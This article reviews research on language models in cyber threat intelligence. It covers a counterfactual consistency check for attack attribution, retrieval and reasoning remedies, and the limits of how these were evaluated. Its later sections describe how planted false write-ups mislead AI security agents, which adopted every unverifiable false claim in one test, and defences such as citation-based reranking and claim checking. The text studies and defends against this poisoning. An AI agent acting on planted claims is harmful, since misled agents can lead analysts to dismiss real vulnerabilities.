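Meng and colleagues propose a counterfactual consistency check to find answers that depend on the wrong clues. A program changes details of a report that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as the date or the victim's industry, and asks the model the same question about each version. It leaves in place the details that should decide the answer, such as the attacker's methods and malware. The consistency score is the share of versions that produce the original answer:

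Ω(y|x) = (1/K) × Σ 1[answer to version k = y]

Here x is the original report, y is the original answer and K is the number of changed versions. The term in square brackets is 1 if the answer is the same and 0 otherwise. A score below a chosen threshold marks the answer as unreliable.

Suppose a model attributes an attack on a hospital to Group A. The table shows invented probabilities for four changed versions. The method also gives less weight to versions where the model is unsure.

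| Detail changed | Group A | Group B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the attack | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Victim's industry | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Victim's country | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Company that published the report | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Only two of the four versions give Group A, so Ω is 2/4, or 0.5. With a threshold of 0.75, the program would flag the answer. It can also choose a new one by multiplying each probability by its weight and adding up the results:

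Group A = 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.875

Group B = 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 2.125

The answer changes to Group B.

Meng and colleagues report that the method improved the results of all 15 models on all 28 tasks, by between 0.012 and 0.125 on measures that run from 0 to 1. Some of the largest gains, 0.068 to 0.115 in F1, were in detecting false flags, which are clues attackers plant to implicate someone else. The gains in judging whether a source is reliable were only 0.012 to 0.032.

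All 420 comparisons showed an improvement, which is surprisingly uniform. Part of the improvement may come from combining several answers. The researchers don't give results for asking about the unchanged report just as many times and combining those answers in the same way, so it isn't clear how much changing the details contributed.

Someone also has to decide which details the check should treat as irrelevant, and this depends on the question. The date shouldn't affect which group wrote a piece of malware, but it matters for whether a patch existed or which ATT&CK tactic is current. The victim's industry can also be evidence, if a group nearly always attacks banks. A correct answer that uses such evidence would look inconsistent.

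Some wrong answers would pass the check. In the MOVEit case, the clue that pointed to Silence was the Truebot downloader. The check doesn't change malware details, so Truebot would appear in every version and the model could name Silence every time. Consistency shows only that the answer doesn't depend on the details the program changed.

### Better retrieval or better reasoning

Meng and colleagues also designed remedies for each cause, some of which change what the model receives. For conflicting reports, the search groups passages that agree, so the model receives two or three separate accounts instead of a mixed list. For outdated reports, it adds dates, puts the evidence in chronological order and favours recent claims that other sources support. To reduce source bias, it requires reports from several publishers and removes near-identical ones.

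Other remedies are rules for the model's reasoning. When reports conflict, the model must summarise who claims what, then either choose one account and justify the choice or decline to choose and list the evidence that would resolve the conflict. When an attack looks new, the model must offer cautious hypotheses, mark what is unknown and list what would confirm or refute each hypothesis.

The table shows how often three of the causes occurred in the general models' failures, before and after the remedies. The percentages after the remedies appear to be shares of the original number of failures.

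| Cause | No remedy | Better retrieval only | Reasoning rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting reports | 25.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Outdated and recent reports that disagree | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Unseen attack patterns | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |

The reasoning rules reduced failures from conflicting reports and failures from unseen patterns by 10.8 percentage points each. Better retrieval reduced failures from conflicting reports by 18.6 points, but failures from unseen patterns by only 2.7.

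Better retrieval can resolve a conflict only if someone has published the evidence that resolves it. If a later advisory corrects an earlier one, the search can find it and show the dates. When an attack is new, the most similar documents describe older attacks, and adding them to the prompt may make the model more likely to treat the new attack as familiar. A team whose model often mistakes new attacks for familiar ones would probably gain more from letting it answer "this doesn't match a known group" than from buying another threat feed.

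The contrast is more convincing than the exact figures. The researchers designed the remedies after studying the failures and seem to have tested them on the same cases, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. The rules also let the model decline to answer, so it may name the wrong group less often simply because it names any group less often, without getting better at attribution. Counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would show how much of the improvement is due to caution.

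### What counted as a failure

For the tasks without a fixed answer, the definition of failure depends on text-overlap scores such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences an answer shares with a reference. As with BERTScore, a wrong version number may barely lower the BLEU score. BLEU also penalises correct answers that use different words from the reference.

The human checks reduce this problem, but people read only a few answers per band. If those few are all correct, the program can pass a similarly worded answer with a wrong version number. The inspection also stops once the mix of failure types settles, so people may never reach some bands. Several of the largest reported gains from the consistency check are in BLEU, which is also an overlap score, so they show that the wording moved closer to the reference but not necessarily that the facts improved.

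The labels for the causes have a similar weakness. At the final stage, people review a failure only if the four models disagree or change their answers, so nobody reviews a mistake that all four make. Three of the four were also among the models under test, so they helped to diagnose their own failures. Agreement on more than 98% of cases is also remarkably high for four models choosing among 15 overlapping causes.

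To validate the labels, Meng and colleagues compared their method's share of failures in each category with the share human annotators found. The shares were very close. For example, conflicting reports made up 22.33% of failures with their method and 22.29% with human labels. However, similar shares don't show that the method and the annotators put the same failures in each category. Human review seems to help overall. Without it, the total difference from the annotators' shares across all 15 causes rises from about 8 percentage points to 15. For unseen patterns, though, the shares were slightly closer without the review.

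Using models to label the answers may also make the remedies look better than they are. A model that follows the rule for conflicting reports will write something like "Vendor A says this and Vendor B says that". The labeling model could mark the conflict as well handled because of that wording, even if the final recommendation is wrong. The case for better retrieval would be stronger if experts had judged answers from before and after the remedies were applied, without knowing which remedy, if any, produced each answer.

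### False material in open sources

Conflicts between honest sources are accidental, but attackers can also plant false intelligence. Security teams rely on blogs, code repositories and community feeds because these often describe a new threat before any official source does. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a false report can imitate the format and vocabulary of a real one, and that the facts of a new threat are hard to check. Because organisations share threat intelligence, one false report can spread to many of them. It might lead analysts to investigate an attack that never happened or to dismiss a dangerous flaw as harmless.

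*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) measured how often AI agents that investigate vulnerabilities act on false write-ups. The study tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 11 security exercises and 11 real vulnerabilities. It counted a write-up as adopted if the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in that write-up. An agent that adopted one might dismiss a real flaw, look for one that didn't exist, or identify the right flaw but reason wrongly about it.

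The results depended on whether the agent could check the claim. It usually rejected a false claim that the program's code contradicted. When the code didn't settle the question, the agent sometimes rejected the claim based on the model's knowledge, and it did so more often with newer models. When neither the code nor the model's knowledge helped, the agent accepted the claim. The table gives the results for the real vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6.

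| Type of vulnerability | Number tested | False write-up adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 3 | 0 |
| Newer than the training data, but the model knew the relevant technology | 1 | 0 |
| Newer than the training data, with no way to check the claim | 7 | 7 |

An earlier Claude model had accepted the false claim in the middle row. Better models can therefore use their own knowledge to reject more false claims, but greater ability doesn't give them evidence about the behavior of software they can't see or run.

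The seven-out-of-seven result comes from tests in which the false write-ups had little or no competition. The researchers gave them directly to the model in some tests and, in others, removed correct write-ups from the collection where necessary. The result therefore doesn't estimate how often models adopt false claims in practice. Park and colleagues also assigned the categories partly by looking at which claims the models adopted, so the close match between category and outcome is weaker evidence than it seems. In one exercise, the models accepted a false write-up when they received it directly, but an agent working through the whole task found code that contradicted it. Whether an agent finds such evidence depends on its tools and on whether it checks.

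### Checking the source and the claim

Research on defences lags behind research on poisoning. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) review the security of retrieval systems in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and report that data poisoning makes up 28.4% of the literature and defence frameworks 14.9%. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) group defences by the stage at which they act: search, reranking of the results, writing the answer, or afterwards, when someone traces a wrong answer back to its source.

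AuthRank acts mainly at the reranking stage. It judges a document by its support from other documents, in much the same way that Google's PageRank algorithm judges a web page by the links to it. A language model compares similar documents and rates how far they agree. If a later document continues the discussion in an earlier one, the system counts this as a citation. A document's score is then:

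score(d) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ [share of j's citations that go to d] × score(j)

The sum covers every document j that cites d, n is the number of documents, and β is 0.85. In a collection of 100 reports, a report that nobody cites scores 0.15/100, or 0.0015. If a report with a score of 0.01 cites only that report, it adds 0.85 × 0.01, or 0.0085, which raises the cited report's score to 0.01.

The system lowers the scores of older documents, raises the scores of documents by authors whose earlier work scored well, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. It then finds the ten most similar passages and puts the five with the highest scores in the prompt, along with their scores.

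Jia and colleagues report that this raised accuracy by about 10% to 15% on a general question-answering dataset with false documents added. They also tried five questions about hacking groups. The system answered four correctly, and the best correct sources scored between 0.85 and 0.94, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for the false ones. For the fifth, the search returned only false passages and the system gave no answer. Giving no answer was a good outcome, but reranking can't help when the first search misses every reliable source. Five questions are very few, and a model could answer some of them, such as whether Cozy Bear is linked to Russia, from memory.

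New intelligence is the hardest case for this method. Nobody has had time to cite the first report of an attack, so a true report from an unknown researcher may score as low as a false one. Credit for authors helps established companies but not newcomers. Support from other documents can also mislead if ten blogs repeat one company's mistake. The requirement for several publishers, one of Meng and colleagues' remedies, has the same weakness unless the system checks where each publisher got its information.

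Rules for handling outdated material can make planted material more dangerous. A system that prefers the newest report will replace an old advisory with its correction, but it could also replace an accurate advisory with a newer, false report. Meng and colleagues' rule accounts for this by favouring newer evidence unless it is clearly weaker. A sensible version would let a new document override an old one only if it came from the same publisher, the software's maker or several independent sources. Other new reports could still go into the prompt, labelled as unsupported.

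Another approach, described in *LRCTI* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is to check each claim against other threat intelligence. The system, built on GPT-3.5-turbo, reduces a threat report to a short claim and searches a collection of threat intelligence for evidence. The model then labels the claim credible, not credible or "not enough information". If the model lacks evidence or its confidence is below 50%, the system keeps the useful evidence, rewrites the claim and searches again. Because models tend to overstate their confidence, the system multiplies the stated figure by a factor such as 0.8, so a stated 60% becomes 48% and triggers another search.

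Tang and colleagues report F1 scores of up to 93.6% on two datasets, one of threat intelligence and one from PolitiFact, which checks political claims. The "not enough information" option is probably the most useful part for security, because a new report can be true even if nothing supports it yet. The method still depends on the collection it searches being sound. If the same false claim is in both the report and the collection, the system could treat the match as confirmation.

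Park and colleagues tested a simpler defence, a prompt telling the agent to separate claims it can verify from those it can't. On five exercises in which the agent could ignore the false write-up and work from the program's code, adoption of the write-ups fell from 100% to zero or nearly zero. When an agent has no code to examine, the instruction can make it more cautious but doesn't supply the right answer. Retrieving several sources also reduced adoption, but only when correct documents were available.

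If a false report gets through anyway, a team needs to find it and every answer that relied on it. The team can do this only if the system records which passages it put in each prompt. The model's citations aren't enough, since models sometimes cite material that doesn't contain the answer they gave.

Restricting a system to trusted sources avoids many of these problems and loses little information about an old flaw such as Log4Shell, but those sources may have nothing yet on a flaw that became public yesterday. When a plan depends mainly on one claim that the agent can't check, Park and colleagues recommend treating the plan as provisional and looking for more evidence or asking a person. A team could let an unconfirmed report prompt an investigation, but require the vendor's confirmation or its own test before using that report to dismiss a vulnerability.
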